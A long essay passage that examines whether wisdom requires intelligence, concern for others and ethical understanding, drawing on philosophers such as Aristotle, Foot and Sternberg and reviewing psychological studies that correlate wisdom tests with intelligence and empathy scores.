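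The philosopher Philippa Foot thought that some people are wise without being clever or well informed, because they make good decisions and know what matters. *Phillipa Foot*, a set of University of Idaho course notes, contrasts her with Aristotle because she held that wisdom doesn't depend on intellectual power. The notes add that she did not mean to play down the role of thinking in virtue.

A grandmother who left school at twelve and would do badly on matrix puzzles may still have spent forty years settling her village's quarrels. She may know which of two brothers tends to lie and what sort of apology the other will accept. Aristotle advises listening to older people's opinions even when they can't prove them, because "experience has given them an eye". Sidgwick suggests that desire and fear hardly ever cause mistakes in arithmetic but easily distort judgements about complicated practical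 odds. When a dispute is about to become a quarrel, a calm grandmother may therefore see a way to end it that her brilliant but offended nephew misses.

In the opening chapter of Sternberg and Glück's *The Cambridge Handbook of Wisdom*, Sternberg calls high intelligence a possible risk factor for foolishness, because very intelligent people may believe they are immune to it. They may think, for instance, that they know everything or are too clever to get caught. He still holds that wisdom requires intelligence, because people often have to invent a new solution and then work out whether it is good.

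Critics can reply that the grandmother is wise only in familiar matters, and that forty years of family quarrels might not help her much in judging the mining contract. Sternberg distinguishes deep wisdom from shallow wisdom. Shallow wisdom, like the advice given in the old television show *Father Knows Best*, solves simple everyday problems that younger people haven't yet learned to solve. Similarly, Grimm (2014), in *Wisdom in Theology*, says that people who are growing wiser can cope with more and more kinds of unexpected trouble, and that the worst kinds demand some creativity. If so, experience can make up for modest intelligence only where new problems resemble old ones.

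This seems right about the contract, but intelligent people also do badly in unfamiliar matters. In Sternberg, Glück and Ferrari (2026), Sternberg recalls advising one of his first graduate students to take the most prestigious job on offer instead of the one that suited them best. The student took it and did not fit in. Sternberg was still in his twenties and, as he now sees it, was unaware of how much he didn't know. However intelligent he was, his intelligence did not make up for his lack of experience.

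The grandmother also doesn't have to understand the contract herself. She could refuse to be hurried and take it to a lawyer. Aristotle considers a similar idea, that people without practical wisdom could obey those who have it, as we follow a doctor's orders without studying medicine. He answers that good people must choose their actions for themselves and for the right reasons. But the grandmother does more than obey, because she decides what to ask, whom to trust, and whether the answer serves the village.

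The lawyer then supplies most of the intelligence needed to understand the contract. The grandmother still needs some of her own, because she has to realize that she can't understand the contract alone and distinguish an honest lawyer from one the company is paying. So the second premise seems to be true, but it doesn't show that wisdom requires *high* intelligence. To show that, critics would have to add that wise people must be able to solve hard and unfamiliar problems without help. That standard may be fair for the greatest sages, but it is too strict for everyone else we call wise.

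### Wise people without good ends

Whitcomb offers his depressed sage and his Mephistopheles as counterexamples to the third premise. He adds a sage who is forced into heroin addiction. Aristotle would have to say that the addiction destroys the sage's virtue and therefore his practical wisdom, which Whitcomb finds implausible. He also strengthens the devil example by recalling the legend that the devil was once an angel. If the angel was wise and fell because his desires changed, not because he forgot anything, Whitcomb thinks it would be odd to say that he stopped being wise.

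Grimm mentions Baehr's reply that the devil is extraordinarily clever and people mistake this for wisdom. Grimm himself replies that the devil is only "wise in the ways of men". The devil is an expert on human desires, fears and vanities, which makes him a superb manipulator, like Tywin Lannister, the ruthless lord in *Game of Thrones*. But the devil also thinks it is better to rule in Hell than to serve in Heaven. If he is wrong about that, he is wrong about what matters most and so isn't wise.

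Grimm points out that the depressed sage still gives advice. Wise people care about the good of their community as well as their own, and the sage is acting on what he knows about other people's good, even if he neglects himself. If the sage knew he could help his visitors and didn't bother, Grimm would be less inclined to call him wise.

Sternberg defines wisdom as using one's abilities for a common good, so he concludes that it cannot serve dark ends. He calls the imitation "dark pseudo-wisdom", and one of his examples is a recruiter of suicide bombers who appears wise. The label is useful, but he assumes in his definition what Whitcomb denies, so the definition can't settle the dispute.

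Grimm's reply works for the devil of legend, who has a false belief about Heaven and Hell. But we could imagine a devil who knows exactly what makes a life good and doesn't care. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could know the good without caring about it. Even if such a devil is possible, he is a counterexample to only part of the third premise, which is that wise people must both have good ends and recognize them. Whitcomb's characters lack good ends or can't act on them, but all of them know what a good life is, which is why he calls them wise. None of them shows that a person could be wise without recognizing good ends. A critic could therefore give up the claim about having good ends and still argue that wisdom requires both intelligence and ethical understanding.

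Whitcomb agrees that wise people are seldom wicked. The only exceptions he can think of are Mephistopheles and perhaps Machiavelli. His explanation is that people who know how to live well will probably do so as far as they can, just as people who know how to walk well rarely choose to walk badly. On this view, wisdom correlates with good ends but doesn't require them. But living well, unlike walking well, often means giving something up, so the comparison makes it look easier than it is. The headman may know that he shouldn't sell the land and still be tempted by the commission.

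It is also unclear which ends count as good. Grimm thinks that a wise person who cares only about himself is close to a contradiction in terms, and that someone who sacrificed future generations for a narrow benefit to his own generation would not be wise. Sidgwick was less sure. He thought that, in the common-sense view, the wise man achieves the greatest happiness for himself and for mankind at the same time. But when the two conflict, common sense "gives no clear reply" about whether the wise man pursues his private interest or sacrifices it.

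Sidgwick's doubt seems reasonable. Some people would call a retired man wise if he lived alone, looked after his health and money perfectly, was thoroughly content, and neither harmed nor helped anybody. They don't seem to be misusing the word. If they are right, wisdom requires knowing what is good for oneself but very little empathy or ethical understanding. The man would probably be a poor adviser, however, because good advice takes some understanding of what is good for other people.

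A different worry is that strong moral views can make people less wise. Ethical Psychology (2025), a blog, summarizes an article which argues that wisdom doesn't need a fixed moral code and that firm convictions sometimes make people rigid. This is a reason not to require wise people to follow a particular moral code, but it is compatible with requiring them to care about others, which a flexible person can also do.

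### Whether wisdom needs empathy

Many people who make the four-step argument have empathy in mind, but the psychologist Paul Bloom thinks empathy is a poor guide to doing good. In his essay *Against Empathy* (2014), he uses "empathy" to mean experiencing the world as we think another person does, including feeling their pain. This affective empathy differs from compassion and from cognitive empathy, which is knowing what someone thinks or feels. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *We Shouldn’t Feel Each Other’s Pain?* (2014), Bloom asks us to imagine that a close friend's child has drowned. An empathetic person would feel as much of the friend's grief as possible, while a compassionate person would love the friend and want to help but needn't share the anguish.

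Bloom's book on the subject describes an experiment that The American Scholar recounts in a review. Participants read about a ten-year-old with a painful terminal illness and could move the child up the queue for treatment, which would make other children, who were probably sicker, wait longer. The researchers told some participants to imagine how the child felt and others to take an objective view. Three-quarters of the first group moved the child up, compared with one-third of the second.

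The experiment is good evidence that imagining one person's feelings can lead people to treat others unfairly. It is weaker evidence that people would decide better without empathy, because the participants read about only one child. If they had also imagined the feelings of the children further down the queue, they might have left the queue as it was.

Bloom also cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) led by the psychologist David Vachon. According to The Psychologist, it found almost no relationship between low empathy and verbal, physical or sexual aggression. Bloom concludes that empathy is a poor predictor of how likely people are to help others or give to charity. That goes beyond the evidence, because the finding concerns aggression, and many people who aren't aggressive don't help others either.

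Other researchers are more favourable to empathy. *The Relation Between Empathy and Aggression* describes a consensus that empathy plays a key part in reducing aggression, though it reports that studies have not always confirmed this. Some of its evidence is that more aggressive people show less "empathic concern". This concern sounds closer to what Bloom calls compassion than to what he calls empathy, so the two sides may disagree less than they appear to.

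Some of Bloom's reviewers think he is attacking a view that hardly anyone holds. Current Affairs' *empathy probably a good thing* (2017) calls it a straw man. The theologian Stephen Pope doubts that anybody believes we absolutely must feel what others feel to make wise moral decisions. If they are right, critics can accept most of what Bloom writes and replace "empathy" with "concern for others" in the third premise. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *Quoted*, Bloom says that compassion and kindness, "along with intelligence, self-control, and a sense of justice", probably make someone a good person. This is similar to the combination that the critics describe. Pathak also doubts that a wise machine would need a human-like emotional system.

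Cognitive empathy is harder to do without. Bloom regards it as morally neutral, since con men and seducers have plenty of it. But a headman who can't tell that the herders will feel cheated may start a feud, however much he cares about them. The American Scholar's reviewer objects that Bloom's "rational compassion" assumes we can understand people's needs without imagining ourselves in their position. Rosalind Hursthouse, a philosopher quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's newer survey, thinks practically wise people can see that someone smiling is hurt or frightened, or that someone who seems shifty is only embarrassed. This ability helps people find suitable means as well as recognize good ends, so it belongs partly to the second premise. Wisdom in dealing with other people therefore seems to require both cognitive empathy and concern for them. Affective empathy may help someone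 acquire these, but nothing in this debate shows that it is necessary.

### How intelligence and good ends might combine

If the argument is sound, wisdom depends on intelligence, concern for others and ethical understanding, and how strongly it correlates with intelligence depends on how the three combine. A simple model can show this. Each person has a score from 0 to 1 on each ability, and the scores are spread evenly over that range. The abilities are independent, so a person's score on one doesn't help predict their score on another.

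Real abilities may not be independent, though independence is the easiest assumption to calculate with. Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, note that the Common Wisdom Model at first presents its moral aims and thinking skills as separate, which suggests that some people are high in one and low in the other. But they object that the model mostly leaves open how the two are related.

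Wisdom might be the average of the three scores. Someone who scores 0.9 for intelligence, 0.9 for ethical understanding and 0.1 for concern would then have a wisdom of 0.63. Each score accounts for a third of the variation in wisdom. This share is the square of the score's correlation with wisdom, so the correlation between wisdom and intelligence is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

Under this rule, though, no ability is necessary. A person with no intelligence could score 0.67 by being perfect in the other two respects. Anyone who accepts the four-step argument should therefore reject the rule.

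If wisdom is only as great as the lowest of the three scores, the person who scored 0.63 under the first rule now scores 0.1. Sternberg and colleagues describe a theory with a similar structure, Glück's "elephant model", in which six qualities are all necessary for resolving difficult problems wisely, including concern for the greater good, knowledge of life, and the ability to understand and regulate emotions. Glück adds that the importance of each quality may vary from problem to problem, so the rule fits her model only roughly.

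The correlation now takes more work to calculate. Call intelligence *x* and wisdom *W*.

1. *W* is greater than some number *t* only if all three scores are, and the probability of that is (1 − *t*)³. Adding this up over all values of *t* gives the average of *W*: ∫₀¹ (1 − *t*)³ d*t* = 1/4. The average of *W*² is ∫₀¹ 2*t*(1 − *t*)³ d*t* = 1/10. The variance of *W* is therefore 1/10 − (1/4)² = 3/80.
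2. Among people whose intelligence is exactly *x*, wisdom can't exceed *x*, and it is greater than a smaller number *t* only if the other two scores are. Their average wisdom is ∫₀ˣ (1 − *t*)² d*t* = [1 − (1 − *x*)³]/3.
3. Multiplying this by *x* and averaging over everyone gives 3/20 for the average of *xW*. Average intelligence is 1/2, so the covariance of *x* and *W* is 3/20 − (1/2 × 1/4) = 1/40.
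4. The variance of *x* is 1/12. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, which is (1/40)/√(3/80 × 1/12) = 1/√5, or about 0.45.

So the correlation is lower than under the first rule, even though intelligence is now strictly necessary. The formula in step 2 shows why: average wisdom rises from 0 to 0.29 as intelligence rises from 0 to 0.5, but only from 0.29 to 0.33 as intelligence rises from 0.5 to 1, because by then one of the other two abilities is usually the weakest.

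**Wisdom with a threshold.** The third possibility is that wisdom requires a certain amount of intelligence, and any more makes no difference. Suppose people who score below 0.3 for intelligence have zero wisdom, and everyone else's wisdom is the average of their other two scores. This fits the grandmother, who needed enough intelligence to see that the contract was beyond her. Above the threshold, wisdom and intelligence are uncorrelated. Over the whole population the correlation is about 0.64, the highest of the three possibilities, because everyone below the threshold has zero wisdom.

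The table also shows what a researcher would find by testing only the more intelligent half of the population.

| Rule | Is intelligence necessary? | Correlation among everyone | Correlation among the more intelligent half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three | No | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Weakest of the three | Yes | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Threshold at 0.3 | Yes, up to the threshold | 0.64 | 0 |

The exact figures depend on the assumptions, and they would generally be higher if the three abilities tended to occur together. But intelligence can be necessary for wisdom even if the two are only modestly correlated, and a larger correlation doesn't prove that it is necessary. Under both of the rules that make intelligence necessary, the correlation nearly disappears among the more intelligent half. Researchers therefore have to include people with low intelligence scores, and see whether any of them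 are wise, to find out whether wisdom requires intelligence.

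## What tests of people show about wisdom, intelligence and empathy

Psychologists have given wisdom tests and intelligence tests to the same people in a number of studies. The scores usually have a small positive correlation, but its size depends greatly on how the researchers measured wisdom.

Researchers measure wisdom in two main ways. In a performance measure, people talk or write about a problem and raters score their answers. The best known is the Berlin test, which includes a problem about a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married. In a self-report measure, people fill in a questionnaire with statements such as "I always try to look at all sides of a problem". Questionnaires take much less work, because nobody has to transcribe and score hours of talk. But foolish people who are conceited may rate themselves too highly, and wise people who know their own limits may rate themselves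 too low.

### Predicting who gives a wise answer

Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes (1997), in *The Psychometric Location of Wisdom-Related Performance*, tested 125 adults aged 19 to 87 from the Berlin area, including students, farmers, housewives, civil servants and unemployed people. Each thought aloud about three problems: a friend who threatens suicide, the meaning of life, and a family difficulty. Ten trained raters then scored all 375 transcripts from 1 to 7, each rater using one of the five Berlin criteria.

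The same people took 12 other tests, which produced 33 scores. Four scores measured intelligence. Matrix puzzles and a test of mental speed measured fluid intelligence, and tests of vocabulary and practical knowledge ("What is a funnel?") measured crystallized intelligence. Other scores measured personality, and the rest measured creativity, social intelligence and styles of thinking, which the researchers placed between personality and intelligence.

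Openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and interest in new ideas, correlated most strongly with wisdom scores, at 0.42. The correlation was 0.37 for creativity, 0.34 for vocabulary and 0.29 for the matrix puzzles. People who described their own thinking as conservative tended to score lower (−0.36). Neither mental speed nor the two questionnaires on social intelligence correlated with wisdom scores strongly enough to count as reliable, given how many comparisons the researchers made.

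The four intelligence tests together predicted 16% of the variance in wisdom scores, meaning the variation from person to person. The personality scores predicted 30%, and the measures in between predicted 40%. We can't add these figures up, because the qualities overlap. Someone with a large vocabulary may well also be curious and inventive.

To deal with the overlap, Staudinger and colleagues chose the ten most useful scores from all three groups. Together, these scores predicted 40% of the variance. Intelligence predicted only 2% that the other groups did not, personality 2%, and the measures in between 15%. The other 21% was common to two or more groups.

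The 16% is a better guide than the 2% to how well intelligence predicts wisdom, because the 2% shows only how little intelligence adds when we already know a lot about the person. Intelligence might still matter by helping people to be creative, which might in turn help them to give wise answers. Similarly, once we know how high basketball players can reach, knowing their height adds little to our prediction of how many rebounds they will catch, even though height is a large part of the reason they can reach so high.

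All 33 scores together predicted about 50% of the variance, but with so many predictors and so few people, some will fit by luck. Thirty-three columns of random numbers would on average predict about 27% of the variance among 125 people. The 40% figure is probably also somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the ten scores that had worked best in the same group. The 16% for intelligence is more trustworthy, because four columns of random numbers would predict only about 3%.

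The researchers also checked whether the wisdom test measures anything that the other tests miss. They first used all 33 scores to predict how well people did on one of the three problems, then added the scores on the other two problems. This predicted a further 7% to 25% of the variance, depending on the problem. So people's scores on the wisdom problems share something that the other tests don't measure. It may be wisdom, but the same raters scored all three answers, and a way of talking that impressed them once would probably impress them again.

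### The average over many studies

*Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) is a meta-analysis of the available results. For intelligence, it includes 56 correlations from 17 samples of people. The table gives the average correlations, each with its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Where the range includes zero, there is no reliable correlation.

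| What the researchers correlated | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All wisdom measures with intelligence | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.17 |
| Performance measures with intelligence | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| Self-report measures with intelligence | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| The Berlin test with intelligence | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| All wisdom measures with crystallized intelligence | 0.21 | 0.15 to 0.28 |
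| All wisdom measures with fluid intelligence | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.15 is small. If scores on both tests follow a bell curve, a person in the more intelligent half has about a 55% chance of being in the wiser half, compared with about 45% for a person in the less intelligent half. For the Berlin test, the more intelligent person's chance is about 57%.

These figures probably understate the true relationship a little, because measurement errors, such as those caused by a tired test-taker or a careless rater, weaken correlations. If 80% of the variance in each test were real and 20% were error, a true correlation of 0.19 would show up as 0.15. Selective publication doesn't seem to have distorted the results. About 41% of the correlations came from unpublished work, and they had the same average as the published ones.

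The Berlin test was the only wisdom measure that, taken alone, correlated reliably with intelligence. The two other performance measures in the meta-analysis had much weaker correlations. In one, devised by Igor Grossmann, people read about a conflict and say how they think it will develop, and raters look for things like attention to other points of view and willingness to compromise. Its correlation was 0.05. In the other, the Bremen test, people think aloud about what they are like as a friend, including their strengths and weaknesses. Its correlation was 0.08.

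This is roughly what we should expect if each test measures wisdom under its own definition, since the Berlin test gives the most credit for knowledge about life. That could also explain why wisdom correlates more with crystallized intelligence than with fluid intelligence. However, Dong and colleagues examined the type of wisdom test and the type of intelligence test one at a time. If the studies that used the Berlin test also tended to use vocabulary tests, the Berlin test could explain part of the higher correlation for crystallized intelligence, or the vocabulary tests could explain part of the higher correlation for the Berlin test.

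They attribute part of the difference between performance measures and questionnaires to the difference between people's best and usual behaviour. A hard problem in a laboratory prompts people to think as well as they can, and intelligence helps with that. On a questionnaire, people report how they normally behave, and a very intelligent man may normally behave foolishly towards his brother-in-law.

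The meta-analysis also found hardly any correlation between wisdom and age (0.04), so most people evidently don't become much wiser, by these measures, just by getting older. But all of the studies compared people of different ages at one time, so differences between generations could hide some growth.

### Fluid intelligence in old age

Fluid intelligence declines in later life, and wisdom might help older people compensate if it doesn't depend on fluid intelligence. In *Wisdom and fluid intelligence are dissociable in healthy older adults*, Lindbergh, Romero-Kornblum and colleagues (2022) tested 141 people in the San Francisco area, whose average age was 76. They measured wisdom with the San Diego Wisdom Scale, a 24-item questionnaire that covers giving advice, managing emotions, helping others, self-reflection, tolerance and decisiveness.

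Lindbergh and colleagues used two measures of fluid intelligence. The first combined tests of executive functioning (control over one's own thinking), such as repeating a list of digits backwards. It correlated with wisdom at 0.18 (interval 0.02 to 0.34), but the correlation was no longer reliable after they adjusted for age, sex and education. The second measured the speed of simple visual judgements and had almost no correlation with wisdom (0.02). They conclude that fluid intelligence explains less than 5% of the variance in wisdom.

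That is good evidence that quick-witted older people don't rate themselves much higher on wisdom than slower ones do. It is weaker evidence about whether they are actually wiser, because people get a lower score if they admit that they are often at a loss when someone asks their advice. An honest and thoughtful person might therefore score lower than an overconfident one.

The researchers also accepted only neurologically healthy people. This was sensible, since early dementia could lower both scores and create a correlation that has nothing to do with wisdom in healthy people. But it also excluded many of the people with the weakest thinking skills. Even if wisdom requires some intelligence, the correlation between the two can almost disappear among more able people.

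### How poorly the wisdom measures agree

If all these tests measured the same thing, people who did well on one should generally do well on the others. Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, compared the tests in 170 people from the Austrian province of Carinthia. Of these, 47 were nominated by someone who knew them, in response to a call in the newspapers or on the radio for particularly wise people. The other 123 were a comparison group.

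Everyone filled in three questionnaires. The Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale covers painful experiences, reminiscence, humour, openness and handling one's emotions. The Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale covers deep thinking, self-examination and compassion. The Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory covers inner peace and a feeling of unity with other people and nature. The participants also took a Berlin test about a person who looks back on life and realizes they haven't achieved what they once planned. To save money, the researchers scored the Berlin test for only 94 people.

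The Self-Transcendence Inventory correlated at 0.58 with the Three-Dimensional scale and at 0.50 with the Self-Assessed scale. The correlation between the Three-Dimensional and Self-Assessed scales was only 0.26. The Berlin test's correlations with the three questionnaires ranged from 0.23 to 0.30. The fifth measure is a short questionnaire that the researchers built from the best items of the three questionnaires, so it can't provide independent evidence of agreement.

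These correlations are very low for tests that supposedly measure one quality. When Glück and colleagues looked for common factors in the scores, they found three, which corresponded roughly to the Self-Assessed scale, the Three-Dimensional scale and the Berlin test. The factors correlated with one another at only 0.11 to 0.17. These wisdom tests therefore show no strong equivalent of Spearman's finding that scores on different mental tests tend to rise together.

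Dong and colleagues are more optimistic. They note that openness and a sense of personal growth correlate with both kinds of measure, and argue that each test captures a different aspect of the same thing. That is possible, but their argument would be more convincing if wisdom tests correlated more strongly with each other than with tests of other things. In a thesis, Leeman gave short versions of the Self-Assessed and Three-Dimensional wisdom scales to 457 people aged 16 to 87. The two scales correlated at about 0.34, and the Three-Dimensional scale correlated equally strongly with crystallized intelligence.

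Glück and colleagues also gave their participants a matrix reasoning test, a vocabulary test and a questionnaire about empathy. The table gives the correlations.

| | Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | Self-Transcendence Inventory | Berlin test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −0.15 | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Empathy | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.28 | −0.01 |

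People who scored as wiser on the first questionnaire tended to reason slightly worse than others, while those who scored as wiser on the second tended to reason slightly better, so a study's conclusion could depend on which questionnaire it used. After the researchers allowed for age, only the positive correlation remained reliable. It came from the parts of the second questionnaire about thinking and self-examination, and the part about compassion contributed nothing.

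The people nominated as wise provide a different kind of evidence, because no psychologist's definition was used to choose them. They did no better than the comparison group at the reasoning puzzles, but they had larger vocabularies, and 38% had a university degree, compared with 13% of the comparison group. They also scored higher on all four wisdom measures, though their advantage on the Berlin test was only marginal after the researchers allowed for vocabulary and education. So the people whom Carinthians consider wise seem to be well educated and articulate rather than especially quick at solving new problems. We shouldn't put too much weight on this, because some nominators hardly knew the people they chose, and educated people may be more likely to be noticed.

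### Whether wise people have more empathy

Wisdom scores correlate clearly with empathy on all three questionnaires, but not on the Berlin test, the only measure that required people to demonstrate any wisdom. The questionnaire correlations are therefore weaker support for the view that wisdom requires empathy than they first appear.

Part of the reason is that the questionnaires cover similar things. The Three-Dimensional scale includes the statement "Sometimes I feel a real compassion for everyone", and anyone who agrees with it will probably also claim to be empathetic. People who like to think well of themselves may also rate themselves highly on both. In the meta-analysis, scores on the Three-Dimensional scale correlated at 0.27 with a tendency to give socially desirable answers.

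The same difference appears with agreeableness, the personality trait of being warm, cooperative and considerate. Dong and colleagues found that it correlated at 0.28 with self-reported wisdom but at only 0.04 with wisdom measured by performance (interval −0.05 to 0.12). Because agreeableness is also self-reported, this again suggests that much of the link is between two descriptions people give of themselves. To check this, Dong and colleagues estimated that wisdom questionnaires with little or no relation to socially desirable answers would still correlate with agreeableness at about 0.21, but they warn that few studies had the necessary data.

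The zero correlation on the Berlin test isn't conclusive either, because with at most 94 people, a true correlation of up to about 0.2 in either direction could easily show up as zero. In addition, the empathy questionnaire measured "empathic concern", which is closer to compassion than to affective empathy. However, participants who said they were good at perceiving and managing other people's emotions did somewhat better on the Berlin test (a correlation of 0.27). This fits the view that giving wise advice takes cognitive empathy, though the result relies on people's own opinion of how perceptive they are.

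### Testing whether wisdom requires intelligence

Wisdom could require intelligence even if the two are only weakly correlated. Researchers test for such a requirement with necessary condition analysis, which checks whether high values of one quantity are absent wherever another is low. If wisdom requires intelligence, a chart with intelligence along the bottom and wisdom up the side should have an empty top left corner, where unintelligent but very wise people would be. The bottom right corner, where intelligent but unwise people would be, can contain any number of people.

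Suppose that six people take both tests and that each test has scores from 1 to 6.

| Person | Intelligence | Wisdom | Highest wisdom so far | Empty space before the next person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Boris | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Clara | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| David | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Elif | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Finn | 6 | 2 | 6 | |

1. Draw the ceiling. We go through the people from the least to the most intelligent and draw a line at the highest wisdom score anyone has reached so far. The line starts at 1, rises to 2 at Boris, stays level past Clara, and climbs to 4 at David and 6 at Elif. Finn is well below it, which doesn't matter.
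2. Measure the empty corner. The scores run from 1 to 6 in both directions, so the whole chart has an area of 5 × 5 = 25. The space above the line has an area of 5 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 15. The effect size is the empty share of the chart, 15/25 = 0.6. If there were no empty corner, it would be zero.
3. Shuffle the data. The corner might be empty by luck, especially as few people are very wise in the first place. So we take the six wisdom scores, deal them out to the six people again like cards, and measure the corner each time. There are 720 ways to deal them, and 96 of these (13%) leave a corner at least as big as the real one. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%, so six people aren't enough to show anything.

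The line also shows how much intelligence a given amount of wisdom seems to require. Everyone in this group who scores above 2 for wisdom scores at least 4 for intelligence.

The method has two weaknesses. First, its result can depend on a single person. If Anna had scored 6 for wisdom, the empty corner would have disappeared, and one large rating error could have the same effect. Second, we compare the real chart only with shuffled charts, in which the two scores are unrelated. If intelligence helped people to be wise without being necessary, the top left corner would still tend to be emptier in the real chart than in the shuffled ones.

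Glück and Scherpf used this method in *Intelligence and wisdom* (2022). They first gave the Berlin test to 318 people in three age groups: 15 to 20, 30 to 40, and 60 to 70. Crystallized intelligence was necessary for wisdom in all three groups. Fluid intelligence was necessary only among the adolescents and younger adults, and only up to a certain level. They then gave four wisdom measures to 155 people aged 23 to 90. Crystallized intelligence was again necessary for a high score on the performance measures, and fluid intelligence may have been necessary in advanced old age.

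Questionnaire scores, by contrast, were unrelated to fluid intelligence but moderately related to crystallized intelligence, rising steadily with it and without the empty corner. The meta-analysis's near-zero average for self-reports combines both kinds of intelligence, so it may hide a real link with knowledge and vocabulary.

The predicted size of the empty corner depends on which of the three rules combines intelligence with concern for others and ethical understanding. Suppose again that all scores run evenly from 0 to 1. If wisdom is the average of the three, a person with intelligence *x* can have a wisdom of at most (*x* + 2)/3, so the empty corner has an area of ∫₀¹ (1 − *x*)/3 d*x* = 1/6, or about 0.17. If wisdom equals the lowest of the three, it can't exceed *x*, and half the chart is empty. If there is a threshold at 0.3, then 0.3 of the chart is empty.

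So there is an empty corner under all three rules, even the first, under which people can be moderately wise with very little intelligence and only the highest levels of wisdom require a lot of it. Finding an empty corner therefore doesn't show that wisdom is impossible without intelligence. The size of the corner is only a rough guide to which rule is right. Measurement errors make it look smaller by placing some people in it who don't belong there, and having few people near the ceiling makes it look larger. Glück and Scherpf found that fluid intelligence was necessary only up to a certain level in the two younger groups, which resembles the threshold rule.

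### Whether the tests reward the right things

The test itself could also produce an empty corner. In the Berlin test, people talk and raters score a transcript. A shrewd farmer who says "I'd find out who she's running away from" may have identified the main issue in the 15-year-old's problem, but a fluent speaker who mentions her age, her culture, her parents and the uncertainty of life will satisfy more of the criteria. If raters reward such talk, people with a small vocabulary can't get a high score however wise they are, and verbal ability will seem necessary for wisdom.

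Staudinger and colleagues report that scores on the Berlin criteria correlated at 0.79 with ordinary people's ratings of how wise the answers were. This shows that the criteria are close to what people usually mean by a wise answer. Fluency could still inflate the scores, because it may impress ordinary people too. The correlation of only 0.13 between vocabulary and the Berlin test in Carinthia is better evidence that the scores don't just reflect fluency. A good way to settle the matter would be to test wisdom by what people choose or do, without requiring them to explain it.

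High scores are also rare. On the seven-point Berlin scale, even people nominated as wise averaged only 3.2, while the comparison group averaged 2.6. Most of what we know from the test therefore concerns the difference between having little wisdom and having slightly more, and may not apply to people Whitcomb or Grimm would call sages. The rarity of high scores also affects necessary condition analysis, because a handful of high scorers determine where the ceiling is.

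The participants were also a narrow group. Most of the studies come from rich Western countries, and they depend on volunteers willing to discuss life with a stranger for hours. Everyone in the 1997 Berlin study had at least eight years of education, so it couldn't have included a grandmother who left school after six, the sort of person who might be in the empty corner.

Answers about imaginary people may not show much about how someone handles their own life. Glück and colleagues also interviewed their participants about a serious conflict and a very difficult event in their own past, and separate raters judged how wise they sounded. These ratings correlated with Berlin test scores at only 0.22 and 0.20, about as weakly as intelligence did in the meta-analysis.

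Finally, the tests may leave out most of the ethical part of wisdom. The Berlin raters give credit for recognizing that people have different values, but not for having good ones. A con man who targets lonely widows could do well on all five criteria if he knew a great deal about families, took account of each victim's age and history, respected her values and admitted what he couldn't predict. Dong and colleagues also found no reliable correlation between wisdom and narcissism on either kind of measure, though only four samples had tested this, so a real link could still emerge. Until one does, the correlations and empty corners are evidence of how much intelligence people need to give good advice, but provide very little evidence of how much they need to want the right things.

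## Practical wisdom as good judgement

Tests that reveal little about what people want have a serious gap if wisdom is a single quality. The gap matters less if good judgement is a separate capacity that researchers can study apart from good ends.

Practical wisdom in this narrow sense is good judgement about what to do when goals conflict, facts are missing and no rule settles the matter. It differs from *phronesis*, Aristotle's fuller notion, because a person can have practical wisdom in the narrow sense without having good ends. It is only one part of intelligence in the wide sense, because people can also reach goals through an excellent memory or a talent for engineering, which don't help much in deciding whether to leave a marriage. It has less in common with intelligence in the tested sense. Unlike a widow deciding whether to sell the family farm, someone solving a matrix puzzle has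 a single goal, all the necessary information and a correct answer to find.

Practical wisdom also differs from expertise in one field. Swartwood and Tiberius mention a doctor who is wise about medicine and foolish in personal life. They discuss a statesman, imagined by the philosopher Neera Badhwar, who understands people and nations but has no experience with children. Badhwar thinks he can be wise as a statesman but neither wise nor foolish as a carer. If so, practical wisdom comes in degrees, and people have more of it when their judgement covers more areas of life.

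### The adviser to a criminal family

Suppose somebody murders a gang boss's brother. The boss wants revenge on the rival he blames, and asks two advisers what to do. The first works out how to have the rival shot without leaving any evidence. The second notices that the boss hasn't slept for three days and that the only witness owes money to a third gang. He reminds the boss that he also wants to keep his sons out of prison, sends someone to check the witness's story, and suggests doing nothing until after the funeral.

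The first adviser has what Aristotle called cleverness. He takes one goal as given and finds the means to it. The second adviser also asks which of the boss's goals should give way and how much anybody really knows, so he has practical wisdom in the narrow sense. Aristotle would call him only clever too, because his ends are bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's newer survey similarly argues that if wisdom is among the highest human virtues, it seems incompatible with a deeply evil personality.

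The philosopher Kristján Kristjánsson thinks that wisdom involves "existential questions", such as whether an occupation contributes to a good life. The second adviser apparently never asks whether he should be working for murderers. If he would regret this on reflection, he has judged badly by his own standards, which can count against him under the narrow definition. But he may have thought it over and be content. In that case, he lacks concern for the people his employers rob and kill, and it seems more accurate to say so than to say that his judgement is poor. The narrow definition also leaves open whether people with good judgement also have good ends. If practical wisdom required good ends by definition, no evidence could show that it occurs without them.

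### What good judgement consists of

The second adviser noticed what mattered, weighed conflicting goals, recognized what he didn't know, and chose how and when to decide. Everyday decisions need the same abilities. Suppose Marta's father is 84 and has fallen twice this winter. He wants to stay in his flat, her brother wants him to move to a care home, and Marta has a spare room.

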